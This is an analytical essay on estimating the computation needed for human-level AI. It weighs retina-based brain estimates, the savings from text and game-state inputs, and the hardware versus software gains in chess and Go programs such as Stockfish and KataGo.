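To apply this saving to the whole brain, Bostrom had to assume that the cortex is at least as redundant as the retina. He saw no reason to think it was less redundant, and if anything expected it to be more so, because evolution and individual learning have presumably optimised low-level tasks like edge detection more than higher cognition. This is plausible if redundancy means duplicated signals, but a region can have little duplication and still perform a function that takes a lot of computation, so we can't infer much about the computation needed to plan a journey from how efficiently the retina finds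 edges.

A total of 1e14 operations per second allows 1,000 operations per second for each of the brain's 1e11 neurons. Moravec conceded that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire up to 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. His estimate was for efficient programs that reproduce the combined output of about a thousand neurons, using a million operations per second for the group. Bostrom adopted the same idea and allowed that very advanced optimisation might reduce the total further, but thought the entry level for human-level AI would probably not be below about 1e14. He gave no separate argument for that floor, and the neuron-count method he described would have put it at 1e12.

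The factor of 1,000 is also a poor measure of redundancy, because much of it could come from Bostrom's assumption that synapses carry 100 signals a second. At Carlsmith's lower firing rates, the synapse-based estimate is only 2.5 to 25 times Moravec's figure.

Applying both methods to the retina itself gives a better comparison because it removes the scaling factor. At 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, the retina's 1e9 synapses would need 5e11 operations per second, 500 times Moravec's estimate for the same tissue. Sarpeshkar assumed at least one multiplication per synapse, 12 times a second, which gives about 1e10 operations per second, only ten times Moravec's estimate. Replacing synapses with an edge detector could therefore reduce the computation tenfold or several hundredfold, depending on how many operations each synapse is assumed to perform.

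Bostrom's caveat about the order of discovery also affects which end of his range a forecaster should use. He expected researchers to learn how to simplify the modules by about the time they could connect simplified neurons into a working brain. If they have to build the whole brain first, the first human-level system will need hardware closer to the upper end, or perhaps a little less if they find optimisations. Only later systems could then run on 1e14 operations per second.

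The retina was a favourable case because scientists could control what went into it, record what came out, and recognise its task as one that robot programmers had already had to solve. In 1997, Bostrom thought the knowledge needed to simulate the neocortex in such an optimised way might be available by 2004 to 2008. By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6e14 operations per second. Bostrom noted then that Moravec's figure had been passed, but that there had apparently been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

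In the same 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that a functional replication of early auditory processing, scaled to the whole brain, agreed with Moravec's estimate of 1e14 operations per second. Agreement between two senses would be useful evidence, but Bostrom gave neither the calculation nor its source, and the retina shows how much the estimate can depend on the ratio chosen. There is also a selection effect, because engineers can replicate early hearing and early vision thanks to both being unusually well understood, and tissue that is easier to understand may also need less compute to replace.

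### Programs that predict the retina's output

Neuroscientists have since built models that reproduce much more of what the retina does, and these need far more computation than Moravec allowed. The older standard, the linear-nonlinear model, multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and uses a simple curve to turn the total into a firing rate. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* describes ganglion cells whose preferred features change with the natural scene around them, which a single set of fixed weights can't capture. A small convolutional network, with one convolutional layer and one readout layer, could account for the effect.

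Stephen Baccus, Surya Ganguli and their colleagues developed larger networks of this kind. *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (2017) reports predictions almost as accurate as the variability of the cells' responses allows. When the researchers added sideways connections within the network, it also adapted to contrast, although they had trained it only to predict responses. According to *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes*, researchers have explained how the retina's responses to reversed motion and missing flashes arise from simpler steps by analyzing the parts of such a network. Moravec's count of edge and motion detection leaves out these functions of the retina.

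Baccus and his colleagues calculated how much compute it takes to run a network they described in 2019, and Carlsmith scaled their figure up to a whole retina. *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations* (2025) describes the version of the network published in 2023, which takes 40 successive grey images of 50 by 50 pixels and passes them through two convolutional layers and one dense layer. Its predictions for salamander cells correlated with the recorded responses at above 0.7, compared with 0.8 for the retina's own reliability.

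The network uses about 2e10 FLOP to predict one ganglion cell's output for one second. Most of that goes into the first layer, which many cells can share, so the compute per cell falls as the network predicts more cells at once. Predicting 2,500 cells takes only 2.24e10 FLOP for each second of output, or about 1e7 FLOP/s per cell. Carlsmith used that figure to estimate 1e13 FLOP/s for a retina with a million ganglion cells. Without sharing, the estimate would be 2e16 FLOP/s.

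He also examined a 2017 model by Eleanor Batty and colleagues, fitted to primate cells. The model is a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one time step to the next, and it captured about 80% of the variation that any model could explain. It uses about 1e5 FLOP for each step of 0.83 milliseconds, or 1e8 FLOP/s. If each ganglion cell needs its own copy, modeling the retina would take 1e14 FLOP/s, which was Moravec's estimate for the entire brain.

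Multiplying these two retina figures by Moravec's factor of 100,000 gives 1e18 and 1e19 FLOP/s, both above Bostrom's upper bound. Using Carlsmith's full set of ratios gives estimates from 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s. If these networks used the least compute possible to do what the retina does, the functional method would not give a lower estimate than Bostrom's synapse count.

### Why Carlsmith gives the networks little weight

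Carlsmith treats these results as only weak evidence for higher requirements, mainly because nobody designed the networks to be small. The researchers chose the input size and number of filters to get good predictions, and they haven't shown that the predictions need that much computation. He is also very unsure how the models would scale to a whole retina, where the compute needed depends on how much of the network different cells can share. And he finds it surprising that the functions Moravec left out would raise the compute needed by four or five orders of magnitude. An image classifier that takes in far more pixels uses about half as much compute as the 2019 network, even though it must also detect edges and then name objects.

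The retina's synapse count supports his suspicion. The 2019 network uses about 1,000 times as much compute as Sarpeshkar's minimum estimate for all the synapses in the tissue. Either the network is wasteful or one multiplication per synapse is much too low an estimate.

Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018) built smaller models in *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*, stacking two linear-nonlinear stages to imitate the retina's layers of cells. These models had thousands of parameters and predicted spikes 53% better than the single-stage version. If a model has 1,000 to 10,000 parameters for each ganglion cell, and each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition every 10 milliseconds, modeling the whole retina takes 2e11 to 2e12 FLOP/s. This is at least five times less than the 2019 network needs, but still hundreds of times more than Moravec's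 figure.

But the two-stage models predicted responses to white noise, a random flicker that is easier to model than natural scenes. For moving natural scenes, *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) concludes that at least three layers seem necessary. So some of the extra computation probably reflects processing the retina actually does, but nobody has measured how much.

The larger networks could also be too small. Their input was black and white and covered a narrow range of scenes, and they did not have to handle changing light levels. They also predicted each cell's response separately, without modeling correlations between cells that the brain may use. Salamander retinas may be a poor guide to human ones.

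The right retina figure for a forecast depends on what the output is for. A robot that only needs to find edges can use something like Moravec's 1e9 operations per second. A prosthetic retina has to send signals that a human brain can interpret, so it may need to reproduce the spikes of many different cell types, and the network models are the better guide to how much compute it needs. An artificial mind doesn't have to reproduce the exact spikes of a biological optic nerve, but to see outdoors it will need some equivalent of adaptation to light, which neither Moravec's count nor the network estimates include. The thousandfold reduction in Bostrom's range rests on the assumptions that edges and motion are all that matters in the retina, and that an equally short list of functions would be enough for the rest of the brain.

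## Ready-made inputs: game states and text in place of raw sensation

Moravec's retina figure covers work that many AI programs never do. A language model receives text and a game-playing program can receive a list of positions, so neither has to find edges in an image. The compute saved depends on how much of the brain's computation goes into producing such inputs.

Suppose the brain-based estimate is C operations per second, and a share f of that is work the machine doesn't have to do. The machine then needs (1 − f) × C operations per second, which is less by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Leaving out half the work gives a factor of 2, leaving out 90% gives 10, 99% gives 100, and 99.9% gives 1,000. Large savings therefore require almost all of the brain's work to be irrelevant to the task.

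### How much of the brain handles perception and movement

The share f has to use the same measure as the estimate it corrects. Bostrom's synapse count needs a share of synapses, and Moravec's scaling by volume needs a share of volume. The choice makes a big difference for the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. It has 80% of the brain's neurons by Carlsmith's figure but uses under 10% of the energy. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes puts the cerebellum at only half the neurons and the visual cortex at 18% of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, but gives no source for either number. Moravec's *Ripples and Puddles* gives the visual cortex ten billion neurons, a tenth of the brain's total.

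| Part left out | Share | Measure | Requirement falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | 80% | neurons in the brain | 5 |
| Cerebellum | 50% | neurons in the brain (lower estimate) | 2 |
| Cerebellum | under 10% | energy | at most 1.1 |
| Visual cortex | 10% | neurons in the brain | 1.1 |
| Visual cortex | 18% | neocortex | 1.2 |

These figures are rough. Byrnes counts about 20 billion neurons in the whole neocortex, so Moravec's ten billion would be half of that rather than 18%, and leaving them out would halve the neocortex's requirement. The motor areas of the cortex are smaller than the visual areas and wouldn't change the estimate much. Only the cerebellum's neuron count gives a factor above 2, but that count is a poor measure of computation because most of its neurons are tiny.

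Some people lack one of these parts, or the input to it, and can still think. A few manage without a cerebellum, and people blind from birth reason and talk as well as anyone else, so abstract thought doesn't depend on a stream of images.

It is less clear that abstract thought could do without the visual cortex, because in blind people that tissue takes on other work. Cohen and colleagues (1997), in *Functional Relevance of Cross-Modal Plasticity in Blind Humans*, applied magnetic pulses to the back of the head while people blind from an early age read Braille. The pulses made them misread letters. Since the tissue stays in use without visual input, we can't infer from blind people how well someone would think with 18% less cortex.

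### OpenAI Five

In April 2019 a program called OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players each try to destroy the other's base. A human player watches a screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the program instead read about 16,000 values from the game's software at each step, such as the health and position of every visible unit, then picked one action from a list of thousands. A chess position takes only about a thousand values.

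This meant the program never had to recognise a unit on a screen or move a hand. It also received everything visible to its team at once, whereas a human has to click around the map to see different parts of it. Nor did it have to choose the order in which heroes bought items or control the courier that delivers them, because hand-written rules did both.

Berner and colleagues used numbers instead of pixels because they wanted to study planning rather than vision, and because rendering every frame of every training game was impractical and would have multiplied the project's computing needs "many-fold". Training already took about 770 petaflop/s-days, or 7e22 FLOP, over ten months.

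That remark is about the compute needed to render the game, meaning to turn its internal state into pictures. It could easily be misread as a measurement of the compute needed for vision. A brain does no rendering, because light from the world reaches the eyes.

Other figures give a rough estimate of how much compute vision would have added. The program's network had about 159 million parameters and ran 7.5 times a second. At one multiplication and one addition per parameter, that is 2.4e9 FLOP/s for each hero. EfficientNet-B2, the image classifier in Carlsmith's visual cortex estimate, would need about 7.5e9 FLOP/s to process images at the same rate. A player that combined the two would need about 1e10 FLOP/s, so the ready-made input reduced the compute by a factor of about four, which corresponds to an f of three quarters. The true factor could be higher, since reading a crowded game screen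 is harder than naming the main object in a photograph.

Even so, the ready-made inputs explain little of the difference in compute between this program and a brain. Each hero's network needed about 400,000 times less compute than Carlsmith's central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain, and it would still need 100,000 times less with the classifier added. Most of that gap exists because the program could only play Dota.

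*CURL* (Laskin, Srinivas and Abbeel, 2020) compared state and pixels more directly, on simpler tasks. It trained programs to control simulated bodies from camera images and compared them with programs that received the joint positions and speeds as numbers. The image-based program was also trained to match differently cropped copies of the same picture, and with this addition it needed nearly as few practice steps as the programs that received numbers. Earlier image-based programs had done much worse, so part of the apparent disadvantage of learning from pixels had come from poor methods. But the comparison counts practice steps, not operations, and each step takes more computation when the input is an image.

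### Tokens and bytes

Text has been through even more processing than a list of game values, and most language models receive it already divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A computer stores English at about one byte per character, but a separate program called a tokeniser converts the text to tokens before the model runs, so the model runs once per token rather than once per byte. Developers usually build the list with byte pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair in a large sample of text.

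In Meta's Llama 3 models, a token averages about 4.4 bytes. A model that ran its whole network for every byte would therefore need at least 4.4 times as many operations for the same text, which makes f about 77%.

Newer designs achieve this saving without a tokeniser. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni et al., 2024) used a small model to predict each next byte and started a new group of bytes, or patch, wherever the prediction was very uncertain. A large network runs once per patch, while small networks convert between bytes and patches. The design matched Llama 3 at equal training compute, in tests of up to 8 billion parameters. Longer patches could also cut run-time compute by up to half, with slightly lower scores.

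*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) introduced H-Net, a design that learns where to divide the bytes as part of its ordinary training. Given the same compute and data, H-Net outperformed a token-based model. A version with two levels of grouping matched a token-based model twice its size.

So tokenisation cuts compute by a factor of four or more compared with a naive byte-level model, but by little or nothing compared with a good one. Models needed hand-designed rules for splitting text into chunks only until they could learn to split it themselves.

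Converting sound or ink into written characters is a bigger step, but Moravec's own examples suggest that machines can do it with little compute. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* describes Sphinx II, a 1992 speech recogniser that ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuitry. It could transcribe any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words. Its 115 MIPS were about a millionth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. People understand speech far better than Sphinx II did, and modern recognisers use much more compute, but even a thousand times as much compute as Sphinx II used would be only about a thousandth of that estimate.

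One problem with using the formula is that the share f measures how much computation the brain uses for a job, which may be far more than a machine would need. If a machine can transcribe speech with very little computation, giving it text instead saves very little beyond what an efficient program would already save. A forecaster who reduces the brain-based estimate once for ready-made inputs and again for efficient perception programs counts part of the saving twice.

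### What Byrnes would leave out

Byrnes estimated how much compute an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need, a few years after people learn how to build one, to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He started with Carlsmith's mechanistic method, lowered the upper end of the spike count from 1e15 to 1e14 a second, and allowed one FLOP per spike. The result, 1e14 FLOP/s, is close to the 8.3e13 FLOP/s of an RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs. He gave a 75% probability that one such PC would be enough.

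He calls 1e14 a very conservative upper bound, but his confidence has little to do with inputs. He guesses that leaving out brain functions an AI scientist wouldn't need, such as smell, would save "a factor of 2 or something". He expects a much larger saving, perhaps a factor of 100, from programming the brain's learning algorithms directly instead of simulating the neurons that carry them out. He admits that he doesn't justify that number.

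He would also drop the cerebellum, which in his view exists mostly to compensate for the slowness of nerve signals, a problem that chips don't have. But his estimate counts spikes through synapses, and the cerebellum has a smaller share of the brain's synapses than of its neurons, so dropping it saves less compute than its neuron count suggests.

The replies beneath the post mostly criticized the hardware comparison. One commenter pointed out that the RTX 4090 reaches its rated speed only when multiplying dense tables of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse, so a dense table of them would be mostly zeros, and the commenter estimated that running a brain model this way would take about 1e17 FLOP/s. Reading the connection strengths fast enough would also take 1e14 bytes a second, a hundred times the card's memory bandwidth.

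Byrnes answered that a program needn't copy the brain's network connection by connection. He thought an adult's knowledge might fit in 10 gigabytes, which the card could read 100 times a second. He raised this to 100 gigabytes after a reader brought up Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised thousands of books almost word for word. Another commenter objected that Byrnes had based the original figure on the size of language models, and so had assumed that those models already held everything human-level language requires. This criticism is fair and applies to any attempt to infer the needs of a whole mind from a program that does part of its work.

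In the same exchange, Byrnes guessed that at least 10% of the cortex mainly stores the kind of information found in a language model. If an AI needed only that tenth, the saving would be tenfold and f would be 90%, the largest value anyone in the exchange could defend for text. A commenter agreed that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, should be compared with the brain's language areas and not with the whole brain. But the same commenter thought that enlarging GPT-3 alone would be like enlarging the language areas alone, and that neither would produce general intelligence. Since then, developers have added images and much more training to language models, which makes the comparison with one region of the brain less apt.

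Processing raw input can also set a minimum on the compute a system needs. Byrnes quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. A critic replied that the chip is too slow to process live video, which takes at least a few operations per pixel in every frame. Byrnes found this plausible, and separately doubted that the 16 megabytes of memory the chip can address would hold enough knowledge. Working from text would remove the video problem but not the memory problem.

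### Moravec on cheap reasoning and costly perception

Moravec's account of the mind implies a much larger f than any of these figures. He argued that perception and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while people invented bookkeeping and similar procedures within the last ten thousand. In his view, we find arithmetic hard because we do it with brain systems that evolved for other purposes. *Ripples and Puddles* compares such procedural thought to ripples on a deep, turbulent pool. A clerk has to suppress nearly everything else the brain is doing, while a calculating machine works well because it carries out only the procedure.

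Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, gives the example of arithmetic, in which tens of billions of neurons together process about one digit a second. Rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, they would do 1e12 a second. By that measure, only about a trillionth of the brain's capacity is relevant to long division.

For chess, Moravec thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, used his brain with an efficiency of 1/30. That would make f 29/30 and the saving thirtyfold. But Moravec had no independent measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. He chose the fraction because the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997 had about 1/30 of the speed he had estimated for the brain.

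It is much harder to say whether science or planning resembles arithmetic in this respect, and Moravec gave examples on both sides. People rely partly on the deep processes when they guess the digits in a long division, using a sense of proportion that may have evolved for sharing food, and when they find geometric proofs by picturing the shapes. But machines can sometimes replace these processes with brute force. A 1963 program by Herbert Gelernter matched a fair human geometer by combining large searches with coordinate arithmetic.

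Moravec did not subtract perception from his brain estimate. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that many AI researchers thought their programs were limited by knowledge rather than computer speed. Moravec replied that the field's pioneers had made a giant mistake in trying to get full intelligence by skimming off the conscious surface of thought. He wrote that most intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second as well as trillions of bytes of knowledge. If he was right, a machine that receives text still has to do much of this unconscious processing, and f is far smaller than the arithmetic example suggests. The Braille experiment fits this view because it shows that cortex that normally handles vision can be used for reading by touch.

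There is also evidence on the other side. In a 2018 remark that Byrnes quotes, Christiano found it quite conceivable that a crow-level intelligence designed for science would outcompete humans at it. And Moravec expected in 2000 that reasoning programs would lack broad verbal common sense for decades, and that robots would acquire it first, through perception. Language models have since learned a great deal of it from text, without bodies. They used far more computation than the reasoning programs he had in mind, so they are better evidence that raw sensation is unnecessary than that abstract thought takes little computation.

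### Who pays for the preprocessing

One objection is that ready-made inputs don't eliminate the work of perception, because human brains did it in advance. The people who wrote a language model's training text had first seen, heard and worked out the things they described, and the OpenAI team had to decide which 16,000 values a Dota player needs. Moravec made a similar point in his exchange with Hanson. He wrote that ordinary computers can rely on people for the hard parts of a problem, such as getting data from the physical world, but robots can't.

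But people do much of this work only once. If preparing the inputs takes an amount of work P and N copies of a system use them, each copy's share is P/N, which becomes negligible when N is large. Moravec noted the same advantage in training. Animals learn individually, but a speech program that took months or years to train reaches every customer already trained, and a big computer at the factory can do the learning for thousands of modest robots.

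The work of preparing inputs can be done once for a body of training text or the design of an input format, but it has to be repeated for anything that changes from one use to the next. A model that gives medical advice from text needs someone to look at each new patient's rash and describe it. OpenAI Five avoided this problem because the game's software already tracks every unit, so providing an up-to-date description took very little extra computation. No such software tracks everything in a kitchen or on a building site, so a robot working there has to extract the state of its surroundings from its own sensors several times a second.

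## Chess and Go programs on old and new machines

Chess and Go programs save some compute by starting with the exact position on the board, and any further savings come from better methods. Performance in both games can also be measured precisely with Elo ratings. A player rated D points above an opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. That is about 76% for a 200-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead. Researchers can therefore fix a level of play and measure how much compute different programs need to reach it.

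### How chess programs avoid most of the search

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move with the best outcome, assuming the opponent always makes the strongest reply. The number of positions grows exponentially with depth. With 35 legal moves in each position, looking eight moves ahead (four by each player) leads to 35^8, or about 2.25e12, final positions.

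Alpha-beta pruning finds an equally good move while skipping most of these positions. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it a pawn ahead. It then tries move B and finds that the opponent's first reply wins its queen. It can reject B without examining the other 34 replies, because the opponent will choose that reply or a better one. The program applies this test throughout the tree by tracking two numbers, alpha and beta, which are the scores each player can already guarantee elsewhere.

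The saving is largest when the program examines the best move first in every position. To confirm that a move is good, it then has to consider all of the opponent's replies but only one answer to each. For b moves per position and an even depth d, the number of final positions falls from b^d to 2 × b^(d/2) − 1. With 35 moves per position and a depth of eight, the number falls by a factor of about 750,000, to about 3 million.

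Real programs have to guess which moves to try first, but they seem to guess well. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites a 1991 estimate by Levy and Newborn that searching one level deeper requires a computer six times as fast. Full search would require one 35 times as fast, and ideal pruning would require one about 5.9 times as fast (the square root of 35). The factor of 750,000 is a saving over a naive program and can't be applied to an estimate of the brain's compute, because no human player examines trillions of positions.

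Chess programs also save work by storing results. Players can often reach the same position by making the same moves in a different order. A transposition table records each position's score and the depth of the search behind it, so the program can look up the score when the position comes up again. The table usually records the best move too, which helps the program decide which move to try first in later searches.

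Endgame tables take this much further by storing the correct result of every position with only a few pieces left. Their makers find these results by working backwards from checkmate and other finished positions. The tables for seven pieces take up 140 terabytes and add about 50 Elo points, according to *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). A program that uses them needs very little computation in those positions, but only because the tables' makers did the computation in advance and the user has room to store the results.

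A better way of scoring positions can also reduce the search needed. Stockfish, a free chess engine that has been among the strongest for over a decade, scored positions with a hand-written formula until 2020, when its developers added a small neural network. The inputs to the network's first layer record where each piece stands relative to a king. A full board has 30 pieces besides the kings, but an ordinary move shifts only one of them. The program subtracts that piece's old contribution from the layer's stored totals and adds the new one, so it makes two updates instead of 30 additions. When a king moves, the program has to recalculate that side's totals. The remaining layers are small enough to run in full for each position, so the program can use a learned evaluation and still search millions of positions a second.

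### Deep Blue's hardware

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, relied heavily on special hardware, with 480 custom chess chips alongside 30 computers that had 120 MHz processors. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second (Hsu 1999, *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*), so together they had a maximum speed of about a billion. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso 2022) puts the whole machine's speed at 200 million positions a second, a fifth of that maximum. At that speed, examining all 2.25e12 positions in the earlier example would take about three hours, while ideal pruning would cut this to 0.015 seconds.

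Deep Blue's speed is difficult to convert into ordinary operations. The Fandom wiki entry *Deep Blue* gives 11.38 gigaflops, or 1.1e10 FLOP/s, which made the machine the 259th most powerful supercomputer in June 1997. Moravec's estimate, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, was about 300 times higher, presumably because he counted the operations a general-purpose computer would need to do the chess chips' work.

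Hsu expected a new chip design to search about 30 million positions a second, which might have let a desktop PC or even a laptop defeat the world champion. Better software later made special chips unnecessary.

### New engines on old hardware

A time-leap test runs new programs on old machines and old programs on new machines to separate software gains from hardware gains. The best-known tests for chess are by hippke, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) tested Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess engine without a neural network. Hippke simulated slower machines by limiting how many positions the engine could search, and ran 10,000 matches between it and opponents that included slower copies of itself and a series of older engines. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at 68 million instructions per second, slightly below the speed of about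 70 million for a 100 MHz Intel 486, a PC processor introduced in 1994.

He repeated the experiment in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), this time describing the method in more detail. Stockfish 8 had a rating of 3302 with 22.5 seconds per move on a 2.4 GHz processor. He played it against a copy with half the thinking time, then halved the time again, and used the results of each match to estimate the loss in rating. These are some of the steps:

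| Positions searched per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3302 |
| 1,092,000 | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

The program lost only 14 points the first time its compute was halved and 335 the last time, so the value of extra compute depends heavily on how much the program already has.

In this version, hippke concluded that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1997 PC, about ten years before the PC programs of the day did. But his table suggests that an older machine would have been fast enough. Interpolating between its rows gives about 85,000 positions per move for a rating of 2850, or 3,800 a second at 22.5 seconds per move. He lists 6,200 a second for a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, so the table fits the original 486 result better than the 1997 date. He warned that his matching of speeds to years could be wrong by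 a factor of a few.

The compute-equivalent gain depends heavily on the choice of date. He put typical speeds at 200,000 positions a second in 2000 and 100 million in 2021, which implies about 1.2 million in 2006, when PC programs reached Kasparov's level. Extending the trend back to 1997 gives a gain of about 15, while using the table's 3,800 positions a second gives about 300. He summarized the gain as two to three orders of magnitude, which is possible but looks like the upper part of the range.

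The saving compared with Deep Blue is much larger. Judging by the table, Deep Blue searched about 50,000 times as many positions a second as Stockfish 8 needed. But positions are an inexact unit, because programs do different amounts of work on each one. Ratings from matches between engines may also not be exactly comparable to Kasparov's rating, which came from games against people.

In the first experiment, hippke also found that Stockfish's advantage over older software shrank on PCs from the era of the 386, the chip before the 486. Leela Chess Zero, an engine with a large neural network, lost more strength than Stockfish on slow machines. It needed a 200 MHz Pentium to reach a rating of about 3000, roughly twice the compute Stockfish 8 needed.

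### How much progress is adaptation to bigger computers?

Christiano raised this problem in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. A new engine might need a thousand times less compute than an old one at today's level of play, but save much less at the level old engines played at in their own time, because old engines weren't designed for today's machines.

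He proposed two matches and offered up to $10,000 to anyone who ran them well. The first would find how little of the old hardware's computing power the new engine needs to beat the old one, which measures improvement at the task the old engine was designed for. The second would find how many times the computing power of today's hardware the old engine needs to beat the new one. That measurement also includes adaptation to bigger machines. He wanted the memory to match the old computer's and preferred to leave out endgame tables and other knowledge that took too much computation to produce.

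In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke ran Rebel 6, a strong chess program from the 1990s, on a modern machine against a current version of Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, a result too lopsided to measure how much more compute it would need to match Stockfish. He then compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021, and found that the older version needed about 32 times as much compute to play equally well.

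Good consumer processors became about eight times faster over the same years, which raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 Elo points. The rating gap between the versions was 379 points on a list that includes many engines, and 631 in Stockfish's tests against itself, which exaggerate differences. From these figures, hippke attributed 30% to 50% of the progress to hardware and the rest to software.

That probably overstates hardware's share. Both gaps compare the versions on equal hardware, so they measure only the gain from software, and the 189 points from faster processors should be added to get the total. Hardware's share is then 189 out of 568, or a third, using the smaller gap and 23% using the larger one. The compute factors give a similar share of three eighths, because hardware's 8-fold gain is three doublings and software's 32-fold gain is five. All of these figures come from games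 of 30 seconds or less.

None of these experiments ran the same old and new engines on both old and new hardware, so Christiano's question remains partly open. Commenters on his post pointed out that modern engines use many processor cores and much larger transposition tables than old ones, and that Stockfish's neural network needs more memory than a 1997 PC had. But hippke found that table size changed Stockfish's rating by only a few points, so designing for large memory seems to matter more for the neural network than for the search.

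### Why estimates of hardware's share differ

Grace and Thompson's group both tried to separate the contributions of hardware and software over a much longer period. Grace found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and that the evidence was consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the gain. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings among 31 chess programs.

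Grace estimated how many points faster hardware adds to a given program and compared this with the total improvement, but the inputs were poor. Enthusiasts used a rule of thumb of 60 points for each doubling of processor speed, but when one rating list changed its hardware in 2008, the results implied only 0 to 30. Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess computer Belle, had found in the 1970s that each extra level of search added about 200 points up to a rating of 2000, and less above that. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats, with "low confidence", Grace's overall conclusion that software contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware across six areas.

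Thompson and colleagues instead plotted ratings against computing power and fitted a straight line. Each tenfold increase in compute went with a gain of 242 points, or about 73 per doubling. The 88% figure measures how closely the programs follow that line, and it would be high even if much of the improvement came from software. If hardware and software both became twice as good every two years, ratings would rise steadily with computing power and the line would fit perfectly, although half the progress would be due to software. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, saying that computing power "implicitly" includes the algorithm changes needed to harness it.

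They also measured computing power for chess in positions searched per second. A programmer who makes the code faster raises that number without changing the hardware, so their measure counts some software progress as computing power. They cite hippke's result for the 486, which is hard to reconcile with a 12% share for everything except compute. At the top of hippke's table, a doubling adds only 14 to 35 points to an unchanged program, far below the 73 points on their line. At slower speeds a doubling adds more than 73, so a single number can't describe the value of hardware at every level.

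Their case that more compute causes better play is stronger, because engineers routinely test programs with different amounts of computing power. But this shows only that hardware helps. Grace's approach is better in principle for estimating the share of improvement due to software, and the time-leap tests improve on it by changing only one factor at a time.

The two works also differ on Go, a game in which players place stones to surround territory, although both give a figure of about half. Grace found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, where a stone is the size of the head start that makes a game even. Hardware again seemed to account for about half of this. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explained 49% of the variation among 104 programs. The figures match mostly by coincidence, because the 49% reflects how widely the programs scatter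 around the fitted line. Computing power for Go grew by about 0.29 orders of magnitude a year, and each tenfold increase went with a gain of 246 points, which makes 71 points a year. That is 85% of the average yearly gain of 84 points. The same calculation for chess gives 90%, so the two games are much more alike than the shares of variation explained, 49% for Go and 88% for chess, suggest. The Go figures cover different periods, but they show that the share of variation explained by computing power is not the same as the share of progress that came from it.

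### What KataGo saved

Go programs needed far more hardware than chess programs to beat the best humans. Thompson and colleagues estimate very roughly that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. Programmers later reduced the training compute sharply.

DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves and predicts who will win, and a search uses these predictions to find better moves than the network would choose alone. The network then learns to imitate the results of the search and to predict the outcome of the game. Repeating this produces a strong player, but it takes an enormous number of games.

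Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, made self-play training much more efficient with a program called KataGo. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of DeepMind's work, had used 2,000 V100 chips for about two weeks, or 74 chip-years. KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on about 27 V100s, or 1.4 chip-years, which is about 50 times less. KataGo also needed about ten times less compute than Leela Zero, a volunteer project, though that comparison was more approximate. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF in a match where both programs used equal search.

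To see where the saving came from, Wu removed one component at a time in training runs of about two days and measured how much longer KataGo took to reach the same strength:

| Component | Specific to Go? | Training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the amount of search between turns | No | 1.37 times |
| Forced exploration, with bad trial moves removed from training targets | No | 1.25 times |
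| Global pooling, which summarises the whole board inside the network | No | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's next move | No | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the final score and the owner of each point | Yes | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and minor rule optimisations | Yes | 1.55 times |

KataGo varied the size of its search from turn to turn because its network's two tasks compete for compute. Learning to suggest moves requires deep searches, while learning to predict winners requires many finished games, because each game produces only one result. Early in training, KataGo searched 600 positions on a quarter of its turns and 100 on the others. This averaged 225 positions per turn, so the same compute produced more than twice as many games as searching 600 every time. The network learned only from the turns with a full search.

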